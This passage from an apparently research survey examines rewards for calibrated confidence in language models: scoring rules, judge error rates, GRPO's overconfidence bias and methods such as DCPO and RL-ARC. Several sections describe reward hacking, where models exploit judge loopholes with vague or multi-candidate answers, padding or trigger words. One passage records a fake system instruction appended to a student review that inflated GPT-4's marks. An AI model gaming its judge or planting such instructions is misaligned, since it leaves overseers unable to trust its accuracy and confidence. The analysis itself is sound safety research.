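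GPT-4, asked to state its uncertainty, answered 77.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.212. The much smaller Llama model answered fewer correctly but was better calibrated. Merging eight new paragraphs for each test question gave an ECE of 0.112, about the same as the trained model's with a single paragraph.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a related method with a simpler task for the reader. It trains a model on both whether its answer is right and whether a simulated listener accepts it. The three models trained this way became better calibrated to that listener on TriviaQA and declined to answer more often.

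### Scoring a review point by point

The reader's questions can also come from a second text. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) scores students' reviews of each other's homework, treating the instructor's review of the same homework as the truth. A language model first condenses all the instructor's reviews of an assignment into summary points, such as whether a proof skips a step. It then records whether each instructor review agrees or disagrees with each point, which shows how common each problem is. Finally, it records whether the student's review agrees with, disagrees with or doesn't mention each point, and a numerical scoring rule compares the student's record with the instructor's.

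Their preferred rule pays more for surprising reports that turn out right. If 20% of proofs skip a step, the scores are:

| Student's report | A step is missing | No step is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A step is missing | 1 | 0.375 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No step is missing | 0 | 0.625 |

A student who hasn't looked at the homework expects 0.5 from any of the three reports, while one who has checked the proof expects 0.7. (Wu and Hartline print the two scores for wrong reports the wrong way round, which would make guessing better than silence.)

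Their proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that the language model reads perfectly, and that on each point the student either knows the truth or knows only how common the problem is. They also prove that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to score higher with any prepared text than by writing nothing, even if the language model makes mistakes.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states a weaker condition, under which the language model may misread a student's report up to half the time if it reads the instructor correctly. This condition is enough for the rule in the table because, for a given truth, the scores for right and wrong reports are equally far from 0.5. It isn't enough for every proper rule. Suppose 80% of proofs are correct, and the language model reverses 40% of reports but always recognises silence. Under the quadratic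 rule, a student who knows that a proof is correct expects a score of 0.6 for reporting it and 0.96 for silence.

The assumption about what students know would be a bigger problem for language models, which are often only partly sure. A writer who thinks there is a 40% chance that a step is missing expects a score of 0.625 for asserting that it is missing and 0.5 for saying nothing. The rule therefore rewards flatly asserting something the writer thinks is probably false. Avoiding this would require reading a probability from the text instead of one of three reports. Wu and Hartline suggest that their rules could improve the training of language models, but they don't test this.

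Wu and Hartline test agreement with instructors in three university classes by ranking students on their average review scores. The most consistent of their four rules scores only the two topics with the most summary points. Its rank correlation with the instructors' marks was 0.65, 0.65 and 0.63. GPT-4, asked directly for a mark, reached 0.84 and 0.73 in the two algorithms classes but 0.43 in the third. Wu and Hartline's rule matched overall course grades better than the instructors' review marks did. However, each class had only 12 to 24 students, so the differences could be due to chance. With GPT-3.5 as the reader, the correlation with instructors' marks fell to 0.18 and 0.11 in the algorithms classes.

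Asking GPT-4 directly for a mark also leaves the mark open to manipulation. Adding a fake system instruction to the end of a review raised its mark by an average of 0.10 to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale, even when the prompt warned about such tricks.

Lu and colleagues keep the summary points but fit the scoring rule to the instructors' marks. Each point has six possible scores, one for each combination of the three reports and two truths. They choose these scores to minimise the squared difference from the marks while keeping honest reporting the best strategy, and call the result the Aligned Scoring Rule. For individual reviews, its scores had a correlation of 0.717 with the instructors' marks, compared with 0.294 for the simple average of the earlier rule. These figures aren't comparable with the rankings above, which average many reviews per student.

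The fitted rule gave little weight to clarity and more to correctness, which seems sensible. But each assignment has its own summary points and only about 23 reviews, so some of the improvement may come from overfitting to those particular marks.

### A confidence for every sentence

Other researchers drop the follow-up question and score each sentence directly. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model rates each sentence, and the reward averages a logarithmic score over all the sentences, with a small bonus for correctness. The table shows the rewards computed with their published code for sentences that are either true or false.

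| Sentence | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be true | 10 | 33.1 |
| 90% sure | 9 | 30.9 |
| 50% sure | 5 | 27.7 |
| Known to be false | 0 | 31.6 |

The model can therefore raise its average by filling the text with safe sentences, or even with obvious falsehoods marked 0. The correctness bonus is at most 1.5, far too small to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues mention an additional reward for informativeness, which may help.

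There was little sign of either trick in practice. After training, Llama-3-8B's answers averaged 131 words instead of 134, and their factuality score was 0.73 instead of 0.72. Safe filler would have raised factuality and deliberate falsehoods would have lowered it, so the stable score is reasonable evidence against both, unless their effects cancelled out.

When the models rated fixed texts, their calibration error was 0.025 on the kind of questions used in training, 0.042 on biographies and 0.062 on a third set. LUQ, an earlier method that compares several sampled texts, had much larger errors of 0.215, 0.295 and 0.232. But the two methods ranked sentences by factuality almost equally well, so the training mainly corrected how high the confidences were. It also made them about 20 times faster to obtain.

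*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies a logarithmic reward to medical reports, with one confidence per sentence or per report. It aims to improve only the confidences, not the reports.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, address padding more directly. Their model lists separate claims with a confidence for each, and one version of the reward adds up correctness and a Brier score, minus a cost of 0.6 per claim. An honest claim with chance p of being right then earns

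p + 1 − p(1 − p) − 0.6 = p² + 0.4

on average. Every extra claim pays, including one known to be false. Even a cost of 1 would only just remove the reward for such claims. This version also left about 95% of the stated confidences above 0.9, although only about 84% of the claims were right.

Liu and Wang train confidence separately, on pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidences. They then give each claim 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus a fixed penalty of 0.6, so a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right is above 60%. Safe but irrelevant claims would still raise the reward, so a response that fails a relevance check gets −1 however accurate it is. On biographies, this raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the calibration error also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. With a larger penalty per claim, the model was more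 cautious and left out more of the facts that a full answer should contain.

### What "probably" means

People often express doubt in words, and a scorer has to turn those words into numbers. For biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude a table of values for common phrases from a 1990 study by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and let it estimate values for phrases not in the table.

| Phrase | Probability |
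|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5% |
| Doubtful, improbable | 10% |
| Unlikely | 15% |
| Possible | 30% |
| Toss-up | 50% |
| Good chance | 65% |
| Likely, probable | 75% |
| Almost certain | 95% |

Having so few values costs little in itself. A model that is 85% sure and writes "likely" loses only 0.01 under the Brier rule if everyone reads the word as 75%. Disagreement between readers can cost more. The average loss from a phrase is

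(average reading − p)² + variance of the readings.

Suppose half the readers take "probably" to mean 60% and the other half 90%. A model that is 75% sure and writes "probably" then loses 0.0225 on average, even though the readings average 75%. Training with a varied group of simulated readers would therefore favour phrases that they all interpret the same way, especially percentages. Training with one reader teaches the model how that reader interprets each phrase. If the reader takes "probably" to mean 90%, the model learns to write it when it is 90% sure, and someone who reads it as 60% will be underconfident.

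Band and colleagues' model mostly avoids the problem because many of its confidence statements are percentages. But the correlation between the confidences that people and Claude inferred from its paragraphs was only 0.63. The correlation between pairs of people was higher, at 0.89, though the sample was small. The calibration errors for people and Claude were similar (0.116 and 0.108), so many of the differences must have averaged out.

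### Who reads, and who asks the questions

The incentive depends on how well the simulated reader interprets the text. A model could learn phrases that this reader misinterprets in the model's favour, and the proof of properness would still hold for the reader's forecasts. The human test is the best evidence that this didn't happen much, but its readers were a select group. Of 117 people who took a first test, 32 passed, and the best 15 from a second test did the main task. Band and colleagues later dropped five whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. They also told readers to interpret the texts literally and ignore what they already knew, whereas an ordinary reader might discount a confident paragraph or recognise a mistake in it.

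The choice of questions matters just as much. The reader-based reward gives no extra credit for safe filler, because filler doesn't change the reader's forecast, but it also doesn't penalize a false claim that no question covers. In training, each paragraph was scored on one question, which was easy to predict from the request. For example, a request to write about the book with the boy in the apple barrel suggests a question about the title, so the reward does little to discourage errors about the plot.

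The biography results suggest that some of the care carries over to other claims, since the model hadn't trained on biographies and the evaluation covered every objective claim. Drawing several questions after the model has written its text, from a range that reflects what readers want to know, would give it a stronger incentive to be careful. Band and colleagues also recommend more representative questions. Someone would still have to decide how often to ask about a drug's dose and how often about the year of its discovery, and the model would learn to be careful in roughly those proportions.

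## Do the incentives survive an imperfect judge of correctness?

Scoring any form of answer requires a judge to decide whether it is right. The judge may be a program that compares texts, a language model or a person. If a method groups samples by meaning or checks a list for repeats, the judge must also decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Training uses the judge's verdicts, so a proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating the chance that the judge will accept its answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right. Some researchers think judges are now accurate enough that this difference matters little, while others think a model in training will find and exploit their remaining mistakes.

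### What a judge's mistakes do to the best answer

Suppose the judge rejects right answers at rate b and accepts wrong ones at rate a. It then accepts an answer that has chance p of being right with probability

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

and the best stated confidence is q = m instead of q = p. With p = 0.3, a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, m is 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355, so a model that is 30% sure should say 35.5%.

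The same formula can be written as m = a + (1 − a − b)p, so these errors limit reported confidence to the range from a to 1 − b. A model should report 10% if it assigns its answer a 0% chance of being correct, and 95% if it assigns a 100% chance.

If both rates are the same for every answer and add up to less than 1, the most likely answer is still the best one to give, and anyone who knows the rates can recover p as (m − a)/(1 − a − b). A designer can also correct the reward in training. The RLCR reward is 2qc − q², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If c is instead set to (1 − a)/(1 − a − b) when the judge accepts and to −a/(1 − a − b) when it rejects, it equals p on average. In the example, these values are about 1.06 and −0.12.

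The correction fails if the judge is more lenient with some answers than with others. Suppose a model can give an exact date that is 40% likely to be right, or a vaguer answer about another decade that is 30% likely. The judge rejects right answers 5% of the time in both cases, but it accepts a wrong exact date 5% of the time and a wrong vague answer 20% of the time. The chances of acceptance are

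exact date: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41

vaguer answer: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.425.

The model scores best by giving the vaguer answer, which is less likely to be right, and stating 42.5% confidence. A developer who measured calibration with the same judge would find no miscalibration.

### How often judges err

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured both error rates for nine ways of marking short factual answers. People checked the facts in 400 answers from five question-answering systems and judged 384 of the answers clearly right or wrong. The table shows five of the nine methods. For methods that give partial marks, the rates are averages. The last column applies the formula above to a model that is 60% sure.

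| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (a) | Right answers rejected (b) | Best confidence when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference answer | 1% | 82% | 11% |
| Response contains a reference answer | 6% | 28% | 45% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 40% | 15% | 67% |
| Language model with the references, yes or no | 3% | 20% | 49% |
| FactForm, a language model that also looks up facts | 7% | 8% | 58% |

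Exact matching did better in an earlier pilot, but still rejected 42% of the right answers. Language models can recognise right answers that are worded differently, so they wrongly rejected answers mostly because the references were incomplete or outdated. About 30% of the answers that the dataset labelled wrong were factually right. FactForm, Feng and colleagues' judge, searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer can't influence the evidence. It consults this evidence when an answer doesn't match a reference. The simpler yes-or-no judge was more accurate than FactForm on answers that the dataset labelled right.

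These errors can also mislead someone who is comparing confidence methods. If two methods give the same answer confidences q₁ and q₂, the judge's error shifts the difference between their Brier rewards by

2(q₁ − q₂)(mark − truth).

For example, suppose the judge rejects a right answer to which one method gave 72% and the other 100%. This error shifts the comparison by 2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = 0.56 in favour of the less confident method. In the pilot, methods chosen with exact-match marks seemed to beat the model's own stated confidence by 0.239, but they were 0.103 behind when people marked the answers. If a user accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the chosen methods would have lost 57 right answers per 100 and avoided only 8 wrong ones. On new questions, they were only 0.017 behind under human marking, which could be chance.

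Model judges do best when each question has one short answer and the judge can see it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured agreement with correct marking on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On maths problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.97 when it compared responses with the reference answer. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. On science and general exam questions, the best matchers agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. When leading models judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers.

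Chandak and colleagues got these results using only questions with a single correct answer, which meant removing more than half of their questions. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) likewise concludes that a reference answer helps a judge when it is the only acceptable answer and harms the judge when it is one of many.

The judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with fixed rules on 99.3% of responses to maths questions with whole-number answers. On legal questions, the figures in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) imply that the judge rejected 15% of right answers and accepted 3% of wrong ones.

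### Answers that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong

A verdict of right or wrong leaves out much of what a free-text answer contains. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes, listed here from best to worst, with the first three about equal. People labelled three models' answers to about 1,000 questions, and the last columns show how many answers fell into each class.

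| Class | Relation to the reference answer | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same words | 111 | 84 | 48 |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | 268 | 232 | 296 |
| Alternative | A different answer that is also right | 235 | 102 | 242 |
| Overinclusive, valid | Right, with true additions | 213 | 114 | 225 |
| Partial | Only some of what the question asked for | 37 | 251 | 73 |
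| Overinclusive, invalid | Right, with false or unsupported additions | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Invalid | Other mistakes | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| Contradictory | Conflicts with the reference or the question | 6 | 3 | 8 |

The order is a design choice, and it doesn't determine how much reward each class should earn. A scoring rule would need a numerical reward for each class.

Between 12% and 24% of the answers contained more than the question asked for, and nearly all the additions were true. Given one valid and one invalid answer of this kind, five older automatic metrics ranked the valid one higher in only 28% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance. A new metric by Yotkova and colleagues did so in 69%. It turns each question and answer into a statement and checks whether the predicted and reference statements imply each other. Yotkova and colleagues didn't test language models as judges on these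 pairs.

### The danger of "A or B"

If the judge accepts any response that contains the right answer, RLCR rewards a model for listing several candidates instead of choosing one. Suppose a model gives A a 40% chance and B 35%. Answering A with an honest confidence earns 0.4² = 0.16 on average, while answering "A or B" at 75% earns 0.56, and adding more candidates earns even more. The stated confidence is calibrated, but the user can't tell which answer the model prefers. The rules for lists avoid this problem because they score a separate probability for each answer.

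Rejecting every addition would also be wrong, because most additions are harmless. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs human graders to accept extra information unless it is false or conflicts with the rest of the answer, and to reject answers that are too vague, such as a month instead of a date. These instructions don't clearly cover "Canberra, or possibly Sydney", because the addition is wrong but the response doesn't assert it. Ordinary models seldom add false material to a right answer, but they have little to gain by it, whereas a model in training would gain if the judge accepted such answers.

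Partial credit can create the same incentive. FactForm gives a response with several candidates a mark of 0.25, before small adjustments. If a designer used such marks as c in RLCR's reward, c − (q − c)², a model could name several candidates every time, state 25% confidence and score 0.25. A single guess with honestly stated confidence would score less on average unless it was at least 50% likely to be right. Feng and colleagues built FactForm to evaluate answers, where this does little harm. For training, a designer could give such responses no credit or score them as lists.

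### Models that learn to please the judge

Random mistakes by the judge do little harm to ordinary training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for all its attempts at a problem. When they reversed up to 20% of the results, the final score stayed within about 1 percentage point of the score from training without errors, although the margins of uncertainty allow for larger losses.

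Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain why in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Training for correctness usually compares responses to the same question, so the constant a cancels out, and the factor 1 − a − b mainly slows learning.

A confidence reward does not have this protection against judge errors. If the judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a model that is certain its answer is correct earns the highest expected reward by reporting 80% confidence, and more training does not change this. Training with such a judge can therefore improve a model's problem solving and still make it poorly calibrated.

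A judge's errors do much more harm when a model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment in the survey, a model trained with 40% of questions marked the wrong way round still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when trained without marking errors. In another, the judge accepted any response containing a particular word, and true accuracy fell from 86% to below 1%.

Judges also make natural mistakes that models learn to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to give long medical and scientific answers, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They regularly looked at the criteria that the judge newly credited a model with meeting, and counted how many of these credits a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected.

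| Judge used in training | Subject | Rejected by the panel, early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for partial answers, treated implied claims as stated, and accepted responses that were merely on the right topic. The last kind made up about a fifth of the cases, and it could lead a judge to accept vague wrong answers more often than specific ones.

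A model in training may exploit a mistake other than the judge's most frequent one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the judge accepted each kind of empty answer by how often the model produced it before training. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A judge's overall accuracy also predicted exploitation poorly. Of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard questions and the less accurate one in only one of three.

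Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model these tricks first, because it hardly ever produced them on its own. The model exploited the judge only on hard questions, where right answers are rare, so each trick the judge accepts has more influence on training. Those are also the questions on which a model most needs to express doubt.

Developers can fix particular loopholes once they notice them. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to overwhelm a model judge with complicated text, and the researchers stopped this by adding a style check.

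### Questions without a reference answer

Some questions have no known answer when the model responds. If the question is a forecast, a developer can wait for the event and then score the response. Neither the model nor the judge can have copied from a faulty answer key, and a proper rule rewards the model for stating its real probability of the recorded outcome. Someone still has to decide what counts as the outcome and whether the forecast names it, so the errors described above can occur here too. Waiting is also slow, and it doesn't help with questions that no future event will settle.

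Peer prediction scores respondents by how well their answers help to predict each other's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models, building on work by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) and Prelec (2004). A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one respondent's answer before and after seeing another's. The second respondent, whose answer the expert has just seen, earns

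ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, the expert first gives each a 50% chance, and honest respondents agree 80% of the time. A respondent earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the other respondent gives the same answer and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if not. On average, answering honestly earns 0.19 and giving the opposite answer earns −0.64. Gibberish earns 0 because it doesn't change the expert's estimate.

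Qiu and colleagues guarantee that if all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no respondent gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives anyone a higher score. With enough varied participants, the first part of the guarantee holds approximately even when their starting beliefs differ. The guarantee doesn't cover respondents who lie together. When at least two of four respondents were deceptive, one expert gave the deceptive ones higher scores, though a much smaller expert did better.

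The method rewards respondents for reporting what they believe, even if the belief is false. If they share a misconception, their honest answers still predict each other well.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it with peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers. But the correlation across topics between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore currently looks least useful for general knowledge, which is where free-text calibration most needs help because fabricated names and dates are mostly a problem there.

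### Are judges good enough?

Current judges are most defensible for short answers with a complete reference. If a and b are each 3%, the best stated confidence is never more than 3 points from the true probability of being correct, and most trained models have a larger gap than that. Mahmoud and colleagues found that better judges also reduce exploitation.

The main objection is that most measurements of a judge's accuracy use answers from models that had no incentive to fool it. Chandak and colleagues say they didn't test whether a model could get past their matchers with vague or multiple answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, one judge without reference answers recognised 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A panel of judges is only a partial remedy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three language models repeated another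 judge's errors in 56% of their verdicts, compared with the 28% expected if their mistakes were independent.

More data from the same judge can't settle the dispute. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, compare a world where every answer the judge accepts is right with one where some are wrong. The judge gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same records, and only independent checks of accepted answers can tell the two worlds apart. Moya and colleagues also use such checks to correct training, and in their experiments this reduced wrong acceptances and increased the number of right answers.

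For calibration, it would be useful to measure the judge's two error rates at several points during training, broken down by type of answer (specific, vague or listing several candidates), question difficulty and stated confidence. The experiments by Plesner, Mahmoud, Lyu and their colleagues don't provide this, because they trained models to get answers accepted, not to state a confidence.

By checking only about 200 specific wrong answers and 200 vague ones, people could distinguish a judge that accepts 5% of the specific ones and 20% of the vague ones from a judge that accepts both at the same rate. If the rates stay equal and steady, the correction to the reward is enough. If the judge accepts more answers that are vague or list several possibilities as training continues, the model is probably learning to satisfy the judge instead of reporting what it believes.

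## Does training deliver the calibration the theory promises?

Even with a flawless judge, a proper reward only determines which policy is best. Training might never reach that policy, and a model that learns to state honest confidences on maths problems might not do so on medical questions. Results so far are mixed. RLCR, for example, produced good calibration on the kind of questions used in training but much worse calibration on unfamiliar ones.

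### How GRPO turns 70% into near-certainty

One well-understood cause of overconfidence is a step in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers use to train reasoning models. GRPO samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division makes models overconfident when outcomes are uncertain.

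Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, half the responses in a group say 70%, and the other half say 80%. All of them face the same outcome. Under the Brier rule, the rewards are:

| Outcome | Says 70% | Says 80% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.025 |
| Event doesn't happen | −0.49 | −0.64 | 0.075 |

Compared with saying 70%, saying 80% gains 0.05 seven times out of ten and loses 0.15 the other three times, an average loss of 0.01, so the honest 70% is better. After GRPO's division, the half of the group that did better always gets +1 and the other half gets −1. Saying 80% now averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and saying 70% averages −0.4. Honesty scored better under the Brier rule because the rarer loss was three times as large as the gain, and the division removes this difference in size.

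Bereket and Leskovec derive the bias for groups in general. GRPO effectively weights the rewards by 1/σ₁ when the event happens and by 1/σ₀ when it doesn't, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of the rewards in each case. Once the forecasts gather above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so the penalty for overconfidence gets less weight and the forecasts rise further. When the forecasts have a small spread s, the push towards a higher forecast is about (2p − 1)/s, where p is the chance of the event. This is positive whenever p is above one half, however high the forecasts already are.

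Their experiments used the logarithmic rule as the reward and showed the same drift. In the first, a tiny model chose a probability between 1% and 99% for artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% for every category below one half and to 99% for every category above it, which gave an ECE of 0.239. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002.

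In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. GRPO gave an ECE of 0.292, compared with 0.036 when it didn't divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated models. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier rule but didn't train a model with it.

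Free-text responses to one question may give different answers, so they don't always share an outcome. When all the responses give the same answer, they share an outcome and the bias applies in the same way.

### Learning to answer and learning to state confidence

A combined reward such as RLCR's may also cause trouble because it has to improve the answer and the stated confidence at once. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that these goals conflict in an overconfident model. Confident responses are more often right than doubtful ones, so if a model lowers its average confidence by giving fewer confident responses, it also gives fewer right answers.

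They prove that the two directions of training conflict when the calibration objective compares a model's average confidence on a question with its average accuracy. RLCR instead scores each response separately. If right responses state 90% confidence and wrong ones 70%, its Brier term gives −0.01 to the right ones and −0.49 to the wrong ones, so it also favours right answers. The proof therefore doesn't explain why RLCR would lower accuracy. Noise may be a better explanation, since Ma and colleagues found that RLCR's training updates fluctuated in size much more than those of their own method.

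The DCPO method rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence stated after them only for calibration. The confidence reward is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and a target. That target combines the share of the group's eight responses that are correct with whether this particular response is correct.

This reward isn't proper. Suppose a model solves a question 70% of the time, can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, and the two parts of the target count equally. The target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. Because the reward uses the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 85% rather than its true success rate of 70%.

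It still worked well on Qwen3-8B. The table gives averages over five maths tests and three programming tests.

| Training | Maths: accuracy | ECE | Programming: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 | 51.4% | 0.287 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 48.2% | 0.186 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 51.5% | 0.175 |

DCPO's calibration is only slightly better than RLCR's, and its main advantage is accuracy. The correctness-trained model also reached 60.4% on maths when Ma and colleagues read its confidence from token probabilities instead of asking for it. The largest accuracy gap between DCPO and RLCR, 41.6% against 32.8%, is on a competition with only 30 problems. RLCR barely lowered accuracy on maths in its original experiments, so a trade-off between accuracy and calibration isn't inevitable. The best evidence for separating the rewards is that removing the separation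 from DCPO doubled its ECE to 0.258 and lowered its accuracy to 57.3%.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep a single reward but ask the model for a second number, its confidence r in its own reasoning. The reward is

right: 1 − (1 − q)² − 0.4(q − r)²

wrong: −q² − 0.15r².

A right answer earns most when the two confidences agree, and a wrong answer loses more if the model was sure of its reasoning. The reward does not measure whether the reasoning is sound.

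RL-ARC isn't quite proper either. A model with a 50% chance of being right scores best by stating about 47% for its answer and 34% for its reasoning. The answer confidence, q, is never understated by more than about 3 percentage points, and this counteracts the overconfidence that training usually produces.

Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 maths problems. On six maths tests, RL-ARC got 56.5% right with an ECE of 0.18, compared with 54.8% and 0.22 for RLCR. The correctness reward alone reached 56.9% but had an ECE of 0.40. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RLCR got 52.1% right, compared with 59.5% for the correctness reward, and RL-ARC recovered only part of that loss, reaching 56.7%.

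DCPO and RL-ARC both did better than RLCR, even though their rewards follow the theory less closely. A small, known bias in the reward may matter less than how noisy the training is and which parts of the response it changes.

### Confidence in a response and in the model's ability

The two parts of DCPO's target correspond to different meanings of confidence. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. The group's share of right answers is 70%, but a reader who sees only "Sydney" needs a much lower stated confidence than one who sees "Canberra". Training on the group's share alone rewards the model for stating 70% confidence in both answers. When Ma and colleagues tried this, average ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.209.

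Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call these response calibration and capability calibration. The first compares confidence with whether a particular response is right. The second compares it with μ, the chance that a new response from the same model to the same question would be right, which they estimate from 100 samples. If a model states the same q whatever it answers, its capability reward is

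−(q − μ)² = average Brier reward for single responses + μ(1 − μ).

A model that answers a question correctly half the time and reports 50% confidence gets a perfect capability reward of 0, but its individual responses get an average reward of −0.25. The difference comes from the randomness of its answers, which no single confidence value can remove.

A model's capability, μ, is its chance of answering correctly in one attempt, and it determines how much repeated attempts help. The chance of at least one right answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, so a model with μ = 0.3 has a 76% chance of success in four attempts. That chance can't be worked out from knowing only that one attempt failed. For Qwen3-8B on a maths test, Yang and colleagues predicted success within 64 attempts from whether one sampled response was right, with a mean squared error of 0.154. The error was 0.013 when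 they used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations, to estimate μ before the model answered.

The same estimate can help a system decide how many attempts to make at each question or whether to send the question to a stronger model. For gpt-oss-20b on maths, asking the model for its chance of success worked about as well as the probe for allocating attempts. Response confidence is still the relevant number for someone judging a single finished answer.

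Models vary a lot in how accurately they state their own capability. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's stated estimates had a mean squared error of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers between 0 and 1. gpt-oss-20b had an error of 0.189, against 0.301 for random numbers. Adjusting the stated estimates to match actual accuracy on other questions cut the errors to 0.027 and 0.022. Most of that gain probably came from lowering the estimates overall, because these models rarely get SimpleQA questions right.

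### New subjects, long texts, tools and larger models

A change in a model's general level of confidence can also look like transfer to new subjects. Lee and Lee tested their maths-trained models on six sets of questions about facts, science and everyday reasoning. The table gives ECE / AUROC.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: maths | Unfamiliar | Qwen3-8B: maths | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.32 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.55 |
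| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.21 / 0.72 | 0.24 / 0.51 | 0.20 / 0.83 | 0.24 / 0.57 |
| RLCR | 0.22 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 0.54 | 0.16 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.16 / 0.54 | 0.15 / 0.83 | 0.17 / 0.69 |

On unfamiliar questions, RL-ARC cut Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.50 to 0.16, but the model's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Its confidence fell overall but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

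Lee and Lee also randomly swapped the model's confidences between questions, which removes any link between a confidence and its answer. The ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below RLCR's 0.20. The increase is evidence that the confidences match individual questions, as Lee and Lee argue, but nearly all of the improvement over the correctness reward remained after the swap. Qwen3-8B's AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that some ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones transferred.

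In other work, too, transfer depends on how similar the subjects are. Wu and colleagues' maths-trained model improved on SimpleQA but remained badly calibrated there. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts correctness from internal activations. Its predictors transferred between similar datasets but not reliably between factual recall, logic and maths.

Results for long texts are mixed. Band and colleagues' reader-based training carried over poorly to biomedical questions, but giving each sentence its own confidence worked well when transferred to biographies. For doubt expressed in words, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted a correction on each of three datasets in turn, and each correction also improved calibration on the other two. The most reliable input to the correction was uncertainty measured from the meanings of the answers.

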